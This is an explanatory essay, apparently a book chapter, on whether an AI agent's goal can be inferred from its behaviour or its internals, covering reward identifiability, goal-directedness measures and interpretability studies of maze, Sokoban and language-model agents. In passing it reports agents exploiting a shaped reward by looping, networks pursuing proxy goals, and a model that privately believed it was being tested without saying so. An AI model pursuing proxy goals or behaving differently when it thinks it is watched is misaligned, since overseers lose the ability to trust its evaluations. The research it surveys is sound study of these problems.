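Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The change is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential.

To see why it works, we can add up the extra terms along a path of *n* moves through the states *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>:

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*</sup>[γΦ(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)] = γ<sup>*n*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*n*</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>).

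The amount added when the agent enters a state cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. The last state's term is zero if the path ends the episode and shrinks to zero if the path goes on forever. Either way, the agent's total changes by −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), which depends on where the agent starts and not on its actions.

Suppose the coin lies in cell 5, reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 10 in cell 2 and 0 everywhere else. The shaped reward adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering cell 2 and subtracts 10 for leaving it. The table gives the immediate reward for four moves, and the total that follows if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

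| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3, left | 0 | 9 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Cell 3, right | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cell 2, left | 0 | −10 | 0.656 | −9.344 |
| Cell 2, right | 0 | −10 | 0.81 | −9.19 |

Moving right is still better in both cells, by the same margin as before, although someone who read only the shaped rewards would think the agent was after cell 2. Stepping into cell 2 from cell 3 and back out earns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and the agent loses time.

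Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that any other change can alter the optimal policy in some environment, unless we make further assumptions about the environments. For an agent that plans perfectly with this discount factor, the original and shaped rewards are therefore equivalent goals, because the same policies are optimal under both however the corridor is rearranged.

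### Which ambiguities matter for which use

An observer who only wants to build a second coin-collector can ignore this ambiguity, because either reward will produce one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalized this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They asked which rewards would fit an unlimited amount of a given kind of data, and which rewards would give the same result in a given use. The data are good enough for that use if all the rewards that fit them give the same result in it.

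Perfect behaviour is a rather poor source of information about an agent's goal. If an agent always makes the best move, its choices don't show how much better that move is than the next best. We can infer this when an agent errs more often between moves of nearly equal value, provided we know how its errors depend on the values. Skalse and colleagues found the same pattern when people compare two examples of behaviour. In theory, a judge who makes mistakes of a known kind reveals more about the reward than one who never makes any.

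Almost all the data sources studied are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. The main exception is a set of error-free comparisons, which gives only a ranking. A ranking isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain, because choosing between gambles requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another.

Using the reward in a different environment is much riskier. Suppose the floor beside the coin is slippery, so that a step from cell 4 to cell 5 succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in cell 4. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the coin and 0 for slipping, the expected reward for an attempt is 0.8. If it gets −1 for reaching the coin and 8 for slipping, the expected reward is also 0.8, since 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 8 = 0.8. Every move has the same value under both rewards, so the same behaviour is optimal in all five cells.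 Once the floor dries, an agent with the first reward still takes the coin, but an agent with the second avoids it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions, a learned reward can fit all the old data and still imply any preferences at all. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on the action's outcome.

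The two slippery-floor rewards are equivalent only if dry floors are excluded from the possible situations. Seeing the agent on a dry floor can settle which reward it has, but watching it for longer on the slippery floor would not help.

### A planner and a reward

So far we have assumed that the agent is rational, or irrational in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain behaviour using a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the complete policy still has to work out which reward function and planner produced it, and any reward function fits the policy when paired with a suitable planner.

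All the pairs below produce program A's moves in the corridor.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the moves with the highest total reward | 1 for reaching the coin |
| Chooses the moves with the lowest total reward | −1 for reaching the coin |
| Makes A's moves and ignores the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Chooses the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move that A would make, 0 for any other |

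The second pair, which resembles program D, describes an agent that hates the coin and is as bad as possible at avoiding it. The third describes an agent with no preferences, and the fourth describes one that wants only to do whatever it does. Since all four pairs give the same output in every situation, no experiment on the agent's behaviour can distinguish them.

This would be a serious problem for an assistant trying to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that an assistant that knows nothing about the planner has no safe option. Whatever it does, there is some reward under which its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

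When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can be run to obtain the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The third and fourth pairs need little more than the policy and a few standard instructions, so they are always close to this minimum. The second pair only adds two minus signs to the first. Simplicity therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the intended pair.

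One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the intended pair is the shortest. That is true, but such a language would have the answer built into it, and Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages that can express operations like negation briefly. Even in those languages, the first pair may beat the second by only a few symbols, which means little because another equally reasonable language can reverse the order.

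Counting running time as part of simplicity would do little to exclude the third and fourth pairs. The third runs the policy once and ignores the reward, so it is as fast as the policy. The fourth pair's planner consults the policy once for every available move, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a small trick makes it nearly as fast. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the pairs in which one part is trivial, but it doesn't exclude the second pair, or a new pair that works like the third in half of the situations and like the fourth in the other half.

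A better objection is to their further claim that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would actively reject it. They offer this as a conjecture, and their evidence comes from people. A full account of a human planner would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. An artificial agent may have no such quirks. In a large maze, the shortest description of a competent coin-seeker's policy is probably "plan the quickest route to the coin". The third pair would then have to contain this description to reproduce the policy, so its supposedly indifferent planner would include a coin-seeking planner. For such an agent, the intended pair is about as simple as any other, so a preference for simplicity no longer counts against it, though it still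 doesn't decide the sign of the reward.

People can judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which preferences are sensible and what counts as a mistake, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observing behaviour alone.

### Choosing the tests

A well-chosen series of environments can reveal nearly everything about a rational agent's reward. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent takes the shortest route to a spot *x* from anywhere in a maze. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like a spot *y* that happens to lie on some of those routes. An observer can find out which is true by moving the walls. In one new layout, the agent settles for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four, which also shows how much more it values *x*.

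They call this kind of ambiguity experimental, because further experiments can remove it. They call the ambiguity that remains representational. It includes the constant reward, which fits the results of any series of experiments, and rewards that differ only in scale or by a constant. For example, payouts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same preferences as payouts of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

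An experimenter who can freely redesign the environment needs few trials to infer an agent's rewards. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, with many pairs in each trial. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent gambles, the experimenter raises α for that state in the next trial, and if it stays, the experimenter lowers it. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from best to worst. Each trial halves the remaining uncertainty for every state at once, so the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the accuracy required. For five cells and an accuracy of one part in a hundred, 13 trials are enough.

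This result depends largely on three assumptions, so it does not refute everything above. Amin and Singh assume that rewards depend only on the state, which excludes the rewards that potential shaping adds to moves. They also assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment, which excludes the agent that hates coins but plans badly, and that its reward stays the same across environments. Given a planner and a restricted list of rewards, their method resolves the choice among training-equivalent goals. Experimenters also seldom have that much control over the environment. When Amin and Singh limited themselves to building walls in a grid of 100 cells, the best method that used a single maze could still be wrong by more than 5 about a cell's reward, when the highest reward was 10.

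Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, doubt that these assumptions hold for agents built from language models. In tests that support this doubt, they asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, to find its way to a goal square in a grid that it received as text. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model collected it anyway in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the model picked it up in 67 per cent of runs.

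We could say that the model's reward function gives keys a small value, or that it rewards only reaching the goal square and a flaw in the planner diverts the model toward keys. Further tests could narrow this down. For instance, if the reward function includes keys, the model should accept a longer detour for two keys than for one. But we can always describe a planner flaw whose effect grows with the number of keys, and then the two explanations predict the same moves.

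### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask a more modest question: how much does it help to predict an agent if we suppose that it has a certain goal? For each goal, they construct a range of model agents, from incompetent to perfect, that are as random as possible for their level of success. When the agent has a single choice to make, the model chooses option *d* with a probability proportional to

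*e*<sup>β*U*(*d*)</sup>,

where *U*(*d*) is how well the option serves the goal and β measures competence. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting model gave to the agent's actual choices, minus the same figure for random guessing.

In one example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model predicts its behaviour with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the goal of getting cheese scores 0.19. If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, the goal scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A constant reward scores zero because it predicts no better than chance, so the measure rules out the explanation that troubled Ng and Russell.

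It also shows that observing more behaviour can distinguish programs that score the same in training. If we treat each command in the corridor as one choice, program B, which always goes right, scores 0.69 for "approach the coin" on the four training inputs, as program A does. On all 20 inputs, B approaches the coin exactly half the time and its score falls to zero, while A still scores 0.69. The test can't distinguish A, D and the lookup table C from one another, because the score depends only on the policy.

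MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the measure always gives a goal and its exact opposite the same score, because β can be negative. The mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 both for seeking cheese and for avoiding it. They point out that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. This restores the everyday answer that the mouse is seeking cheese, but it assumes that agents are better than chance at getting what they want, which is an assumption about planners.

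The goal with the highest score may also be narrower than the one the agent was made to pursue. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for target areas of one to four squares. As the area grew, the score for the true reward fell, because more policies would reach the target by chance. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target area, so "reach these particular squares" predicted its path better than the reward it was optimal for. Starting the agent elsewhere could distinguish these two goals.

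The score also depends on which outcomes the observer thinks to measure. Any agent that never acts at random gets a perfect score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, so we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it writes. Rajcic and Søgaard add a case in which the goal is certain to be achieved. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, the mouse's movements don't show whether it wanted to end up there.

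### Known goals and unknown beliefs

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do, because its actions also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can still predict. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, that the observer can see the utility in the data, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the training environment. They do not assume that the agent's causal model is correct. Several causal models may fit the same training data but make different predictions about a new environment.

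Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. In training, 40 per cent of patients had a certain level of blood pressure. Among all patients, 40 per cent had that level and recovered when they got treatment 1, and 20 per cent did when they got treatment 0. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which brings everybody to that level. The AI has no data on how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment at the new level, so it could believe anything about them. If it believes that all of them would recover with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1, it will expect treatment 1 to do worse by

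(0.2 + 0.6) − 0.4 = 0.4.

If it believes the reverse, it expects treatment 1 to do better by (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8. The observer can't rule out either choice.

The general bounds also compare the lowest value the agent could place on one action with the highest value it could place on another. If the first value is greater, an observer can be sure that the agent will not take the second action, even without knowing the agent's beliefs. The bounds get tighter if the new condition was common in training or if the agent has learned in several environments. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out no action if the agent knows that something about a variable has changed but not how.

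They also consider an AI that has learned to pursue a stand-in for recovery, such as its own notion of a healthy patient. If the stand-in is present in at least 90 per cent of recoveries, the AI might expect treatment 1 to do worse by as much as 0.64, instead of 0.4. If nothing connects the stand-in to recovery, any preference is possible. Uncertainty about the AI's goal adds to uncertainty about its beliefs, and a surprising choice in a new environment may come from either the goal or the beliefs. Both are underdetermined, and observing the choice would make them less so.

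### When the agent changes

Fully equivalent goals can lead to different behaviour if the agent changes. Suppose engineers keep the shaped reward from the corridor, which gives 9 for entering cell 2 and subtracts 10 for leaving it, but lower the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5. Going from cell 3 to cell 2 and back now yields 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, and the agent can repeat the trip forever. With later trips discounted, the total is 4/(1 − 0.25), or about 5.3. An agent in cell 4, beside the coin, would get 1 for taking it and about 2.7 for turning back to begin the loop, so it turns back. With the original reward, it would take the coin under either discount factor.

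The two rewards also produce different behaviour with a cruder planner. Under the shaped reward, a planner that looks only one move ahead would always step left from cell 3, so it would never reach the coin from there. If engineers replace the coin-hating bungler's planner with one that maximizes reward, the agent will start to run away from the coin. New abilities are less of a problem for shaping. If the agent learns to jump over a cell, the shaping rewards for entering and leaving cell 2 still cancel, and the best route is the same under both rewards.

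A difference between rewards may therefore affect what an agent's successor does, even if the present agent's behaviour could never reveal it. But these predictions assume that the reward stays the same while the planner changes. That is reasonable for a program whose engineers wrote the two as separate parts. Further training of a neural network, however, can change any of its weights, and the network may not store a reward and a planner in separate groups of weights. If it doesn't, there may be no fact about which of two fully equivalent rewards it would keep when its planner changed. If it does, the difference between the rewards is real, and the evidence for it is inside the network.

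Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. More behaviour could help distinguish these explanations, such as what she does when she knows his cards. Her program, if it were available, could also help. If she wants the money, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants to lose, the program estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. We could therefore infer her aim from the program, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really does represent her chance of winning.

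## Looking for a goal inside the network

Alice's poker program could reveal her aim because one of its quantities represents her chance of winning. But a trained network's states are unlabeled, so anyone looking for a goal in them must first work out what they represent, and then show that they guide its behavior.

A reasonable test for a goal inside a network has three parts. First, an observer can use a fairly simple mapping to read information about a target from an internal state, even on unfamiliar inputs. Second, the network's actions depend on that state, so deleting it makes the network worse at reaching the target. Third, changing the state directs the network toward a different target. The second part is necessary because, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues found, swapping a state can change a model's answer even if the model hardly depends on that state.

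In the corridor, this test distinguishes program B from programs A, C and D, but does not distinguish those three from one another. Suppose the agent is in cell 3, the coin is in cell 5, and one state of the network holds the coin's position. We change that state from 5 to 1. Program A now calculates that moving left would leave it one cell from the coin and moving right would leave it three cells away, so it goes left. Program C looks up the entry for an agent in cell 3 and a coin in cell 1, which is also "left". Program D finds the move away from the coin and reverses it, so it goes left too, while program B still goes right.

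The test therefore tells coin-seeking apart from right-going without moving the coin. It can't tell A, C and D apart, because editing the represented position has the same effect as moving the coin, and all three programs respond to that in the same way. To tell A from C, we would have to edit a later state, such as one of the two distances that A compares.

### Cheese and the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, applied much of this test to a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes headed for the corner, and occasionally did neither.

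The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical rule based on three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, so the choice was not random. One of the three was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the paths separate. It helped to predict the choice even among mazes with the same walking distance, which suggests that the network responds to cheese that looks close.

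About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, high values mark the position of the cheese. To test whether the network uses these 11 channels, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the point of choice in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the information they carry about the cheese's position, though they seem to carry some other information too.

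The researchers also changed a single number, setting one of the 256 values in one channel to 5.5, and the network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured the steering by the average probability of each step on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. Placing real cheese on the square worked even better, so the network probably has other cheese-tracking parts that the researchers did not find. The network was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

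These edits changed where the network acted as though the cheese was, but not its tendency to seek cheese. Another experiment came closer to changing that tendency. The researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity as it ran. The network went for the cheese much less often. But the subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so this too may have changed what the network detects.

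The evidence for two drives is better. A second vector, which the researchers made by comparing mazes with higher and lower top-right points, drew the network toward the corner when they added it. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The separate edits suggest that the two attractions depend on partly separate activity, although an observer of the network's moves might describe it as having one reward function that assigns value to both cheese and the corner. However, each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector didn't increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector didn't reduce corner-seeking.

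Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one prevails. Such a network, like the delivery robot with two aims, has several goals rather than a single indeterminate one.

### Plans for pushing boxes

Finding a state that marks the cheese's position explains little about how a network chooses its route. Studies of networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares, have gone further. A careless push can make a level impossible to solve, so planning ahead is useful. These networks learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game for simulating moves.

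Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They tested a network on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. For each square, a small linear probe used 32 numbers from the corresponding place in the network to predict whether the network would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. A second set of probes predicted how the network would move onto each square.

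Both did far better than similar probes that read the board directly. Probes that also read the neighbouring places did only slightly better, so the network appears to store each part of its plan at the matching square.

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, a short path appeared first and was replaced by a longer one when the short one was blocked. Paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. The researchers steered the network's behaviour by altering the stored plans. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra time to compute.

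The search is partly visible in the weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found channels in a Sokoban network that each stand for one direction. High activity at a square means a box there will move in that direction. The weights between these channels encode how each move changes a box's position, and they extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over.

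This is good evidence that the network does something that program C doesn't, because a table of answers has no partial routes to extend or erase. An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), reported plans that predicted a network's actions about 50 steps ahead. It also described getting the network to work on puzzles much larger than those in its training, for which a table would have had no entries.

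The earlier study also explains why the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the circling gives the network extra time to compute before it commits to a push, and that training rewards it for this. Someone who inferred the network's goals from its moves might conclude that it places a small value on walking about. Internal evidence can thus distinguish a means from an end when a short record of behaviour would be misleading.

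The Sokoban studies provide less evidence about which goal the network has. In its training levels, solving the puzzle always meant putting boxes on targets. Unlike the maze experiments, none of these studies tested that goal against another that fit training equally well. It is also unclear whether the network has a mesa-objective. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the system must represent the objective and use it to score its options. In the mechanism Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the preference for targets seems to consist in paths growing backward from them. Whether that counts as a represented objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

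### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked inside GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that picked up a useless key on its way to a goal square. But when a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance.

To test whether the model represents the grid, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or outside the grid. A small non-linear probe classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly overall and 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe on the same grids. The decoded maps were blurred. The probe correctly labelled the goal square in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring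 squares as the goal too. Its best guess was, on average, less than two steps from the goal.

A blurred map could explain some of the model's mistakes. The researchers worked out the best moves on each decoded map, and 82.5 per cent of the model's actual moves were among them. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than from weak pursuit of the goal.

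That is possible, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The real grid accounted for about 87 per cent of the model's moves on average across grid sizes, more than the decoded grid did. Also, two of the four moves are often equally good in open areas, so even an inaccurate map would make many mistakes look sensible.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Using activity recorded after the model had written out its reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent using activity recorded before the reasoning and 25 per cent for guessing. Longer plans were easier to predict from activity recorded before the reasoning, though only by a small absolute margin. The probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

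These results meet the first part of the test, but the evidence for the third part is weak. The researchers took pairs of small grids that called for different moves and copied activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the places where the probes had read the map. Copying every layer at the part of the text that describes the grid did change the move, but this is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid, so it tells us little about which internal state guides the choice. The probes read a location from the model's internal state, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses that state to choose its moves.

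We don't yet know why the model is drawn to keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the instruction to reach the goal may compete with associations from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. In that case, the model would have a second drive. Alternatively, it might sometimes mistakenly represent the key as a goal square. Their map probes had no category for keys, so their results don't distinguish these explanations. One could check whether the decoded maps show a goal at the key's position on the runs where the model goes astray.

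### Probes for goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to detect whether a system is goal-directed at all, without identifying its goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Xu and Rivera compare two ways in which a policy π could have arisen. One is to pick a reward function at random and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The other is to pick a policy at random. Their measure is the ratio

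*G*(π) = P(π | optimized) / P(π | random).

If the two sources are equally common, a classifier can estimate the ratio. When it gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from optimization, *G* is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In artificial environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Optimized policies stayed less often and tended to keep more future states within reach.

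In a related experiment, Xu and Rivera compared sparse rewards, which depend on few events, with dense ones. They expect sparse rewards to require more foresight. They trained versions of the 7-billion-weight language model Llama 2 on school mathematics problems. One version received feedback on a single random word or word fragment in each text, another on ten, and another on all of them. Using the models' internal activity, a classifier correctly ranked the versions by how sparse their rewards were, even when they had learned from a different set of problems.

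All the versions learned to reproduce solutions to mathematics problems, so the classifier detected a difference in how much of each solution received feedback during training, not a difference in goals. Calling the version with less feedback more goal-directed requires a further inference. A probe of this kind couldn't distinguish a model that seeks the coin from one that seeks the right-hand end.

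### A thousand networks and two tasks

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such probe can work, mainly because of multiple realizability. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 "linear feed-forward" networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks required sorting points into two clusters, but the clusters were in different places. They then used linear and non-linear probes to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both kinds of probe did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that for most problems "most pairs of goals become indistinguishable".

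The conclusion is much stronger than the result supports. A network's weights determine its output for every input. If two networks classify some point differently, anyone with the weights can find the difference by running both. So the probes failed either because the difference was hard to read in that form or because there was no difference.

Which of these is more likely depends on the architecture, and Rajcic and Søgaard don't report how many layers or hidden units the networks had. Hidden units are those between the input and the output, and their order is arbitrary. If we swap two hidden units with all their connections, the list of weights changes but the function doesn't. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A probe applied to the seventh weight on the list may therefore be examining a different unit in each network.

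Purely linear networks have even more freedom. With one hidden layer and one output, the influence of input *j* on the output is

*u*<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *v*<sub>*i*</sub>*w*<sub>*ij*</sub>,

where *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the weight from input *j* to hidden unit *i*, and *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight from that unit to the output. Reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit leaves each *u*<sub>*j*</sub> as it was. If training starts from random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, each raw weight will average about zero on both tasks, and a linear probe has nothing to find. Multiplying out the weights gives the *u*<sub>*j*</sub>, which are the same in every arrangement. This is a problem of poor coordinates, and simple arithmetic solves it.

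A network without hidden units has nothing to reorder, so a different explanation applies. Suppose the first task is to separate points near (2, 0) from points near (−2, 0), and the second is to separate points near (0, 2) from points near (0, −2). A network with weights (1, 0) does the first, one with weights (0, 1) does the second, and one with weights (1, 1) does both. We know what function the last network computes, but we can't tell which task it learned from.

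The weights that solve a task of this kind always form a convex set, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. When two such sets don't overlap, a flat boundary can separate them. So if no single network without hidden units could solve both tasks, some linear probe must be able to tell the two groups apart. If the probes performed at chance, then either they failed to learn this boundary or the tasks overlapped so much that many networks could do both.

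Other studies have had more success where the coordinates were comparable. Xu and Rivera worked with retrained copies of one language model, so each position in the network probably had a similar role in every copy. Taufeeque and colleagues read a function from weights only after working out from the network's activity what each channel represented. Sun and Toneva's comparison of algorithms allows for linear changes of coordinates. A probe's failure on raw weights is therefore not evidence that a network lacks a determinate goal.

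### Goals without an inner target

Rajcic and Søgaard make two further arguments that don't depend on the experiment. One is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow is searching for cheese, even if nothing in its brain distinguishes cheese from other yellow things. An astronaut may believe she is flying to the Evening Star when her destination is Venus.

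The mouse's case applies directly to the maze network, which receives each maze as a picture of 64 by 64 coloured pixels. The 11 channels track whatever in the picture marks the cheese. Calling their target "cheese" instead of "that patch of colour" relies on the two always appearing together in the mazes. Putting the same colour on another object would show whether the network follows the cheese or the colour. No such test can separate the Evening Star from Venus, because they are the same object, but for the same reason an astronaut who reaches one also reaches the other.

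Rajcic and Søgaard's other argument comes from neuroscience. El-Gaby and colleagues found that mice encode their progress through a task and can use the same pattern for several outcomes. On this view, an animal can behave in a goal-directed way without representing the goal, so a search for the goal's representation may find nothing. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents.

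Failing the test doesn't show that a system has no goal, though passing it is good evidence of an internal target. An agent in the corridor could follow the coin by comparing the strength of a signal on its left and right, without any state that holds the coin's position. It would fail the first part of the test and still go to the coin every time. Researchers can also read and edit a progress signal, so it gives them another place to look.

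### How much of the network must we understand?

The maze study found a cheese-tracking mechanism without explaining the whole network. That is enough to support the claim that the network has *some* tendency to seek cheese. It is harder to show that cheese is its only goal, because an unexamined part of the network could contain another drive. Ruling that out would require a nearly complete account of the network.

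The prospects for such an account are now disputed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team at Anthropic long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey also justifies the change on the practical grounds that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and that investigations of bad behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. Google DeepMind made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

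Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. In one early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer seemed to have a clear role. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them did. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models can be described concisely and their activity can be predicted. Cammarata calls the larger claim a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't tell us the network's goal. For that, we need to know how the neurons together select an action, as in the Sokoban studies.

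A newer approach translates internal activity into ordinary language instead of analyzing components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One learns to describe a pattern of activity in words, and the other learns to rebuild the pattern from that description alone. In pre-release checks of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods.

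Researchers could read in a description like this that a model is trying to reach something, but that could be wrong because the training rewards only accurate rebuilding of the activity. If the first copy always wrote "toward" for "away from" and the second learned to reverse the words, the pair would rebuild the activity just as well. Such a code is unlikely because both start as copies of a model that uses these words normally, but accurate rebuilding doesn't rule it out. To check the description, researchers would have to change the activity and see which way the model goes.

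## Theories of what gives a system one goal rather than another

Changing a network's activity can show what a state does, but that may not settle what the state is about. Suppose a state sends an agent to the right-hand end of a corridor, where the coin has always been. The agent's goal could be to get the coin or to reach the end of the corridor. Philosophers have asked the same kind of question about words, thoughts and the brains of frogs. They use the word "content" for what a state represents or aims at, and they have several theories of what gives a state one content rather than another. If one of these theories can single out a network's goal, step 3 of the argument from many algorithms fails.

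### Rabbits, quus and flies

Quine imagined a linguist among people who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts", since those are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could point to two ears and ask whether they belong to the same gavagai, but would first have to translate the word for "same", and a suitable translation of that word makes "undetached rabbit parts" fit again. Quine concluded that no fact makes one translation right. This particular indeterminacy is harmless for goals, because an agent that reaches a coin also reaches all its undetached parts.

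Saul Kripke gives a more troubling example. Suppose a girl has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines "quus" as a function that gives the same answer as "plus" if both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. All her past sums fit both functions, so they cannot establish that she meant plus. Bergman (2021) explains in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that past use alone places no limit on future use, because whatever the next answer is, some rule will fit both it and the old answers.

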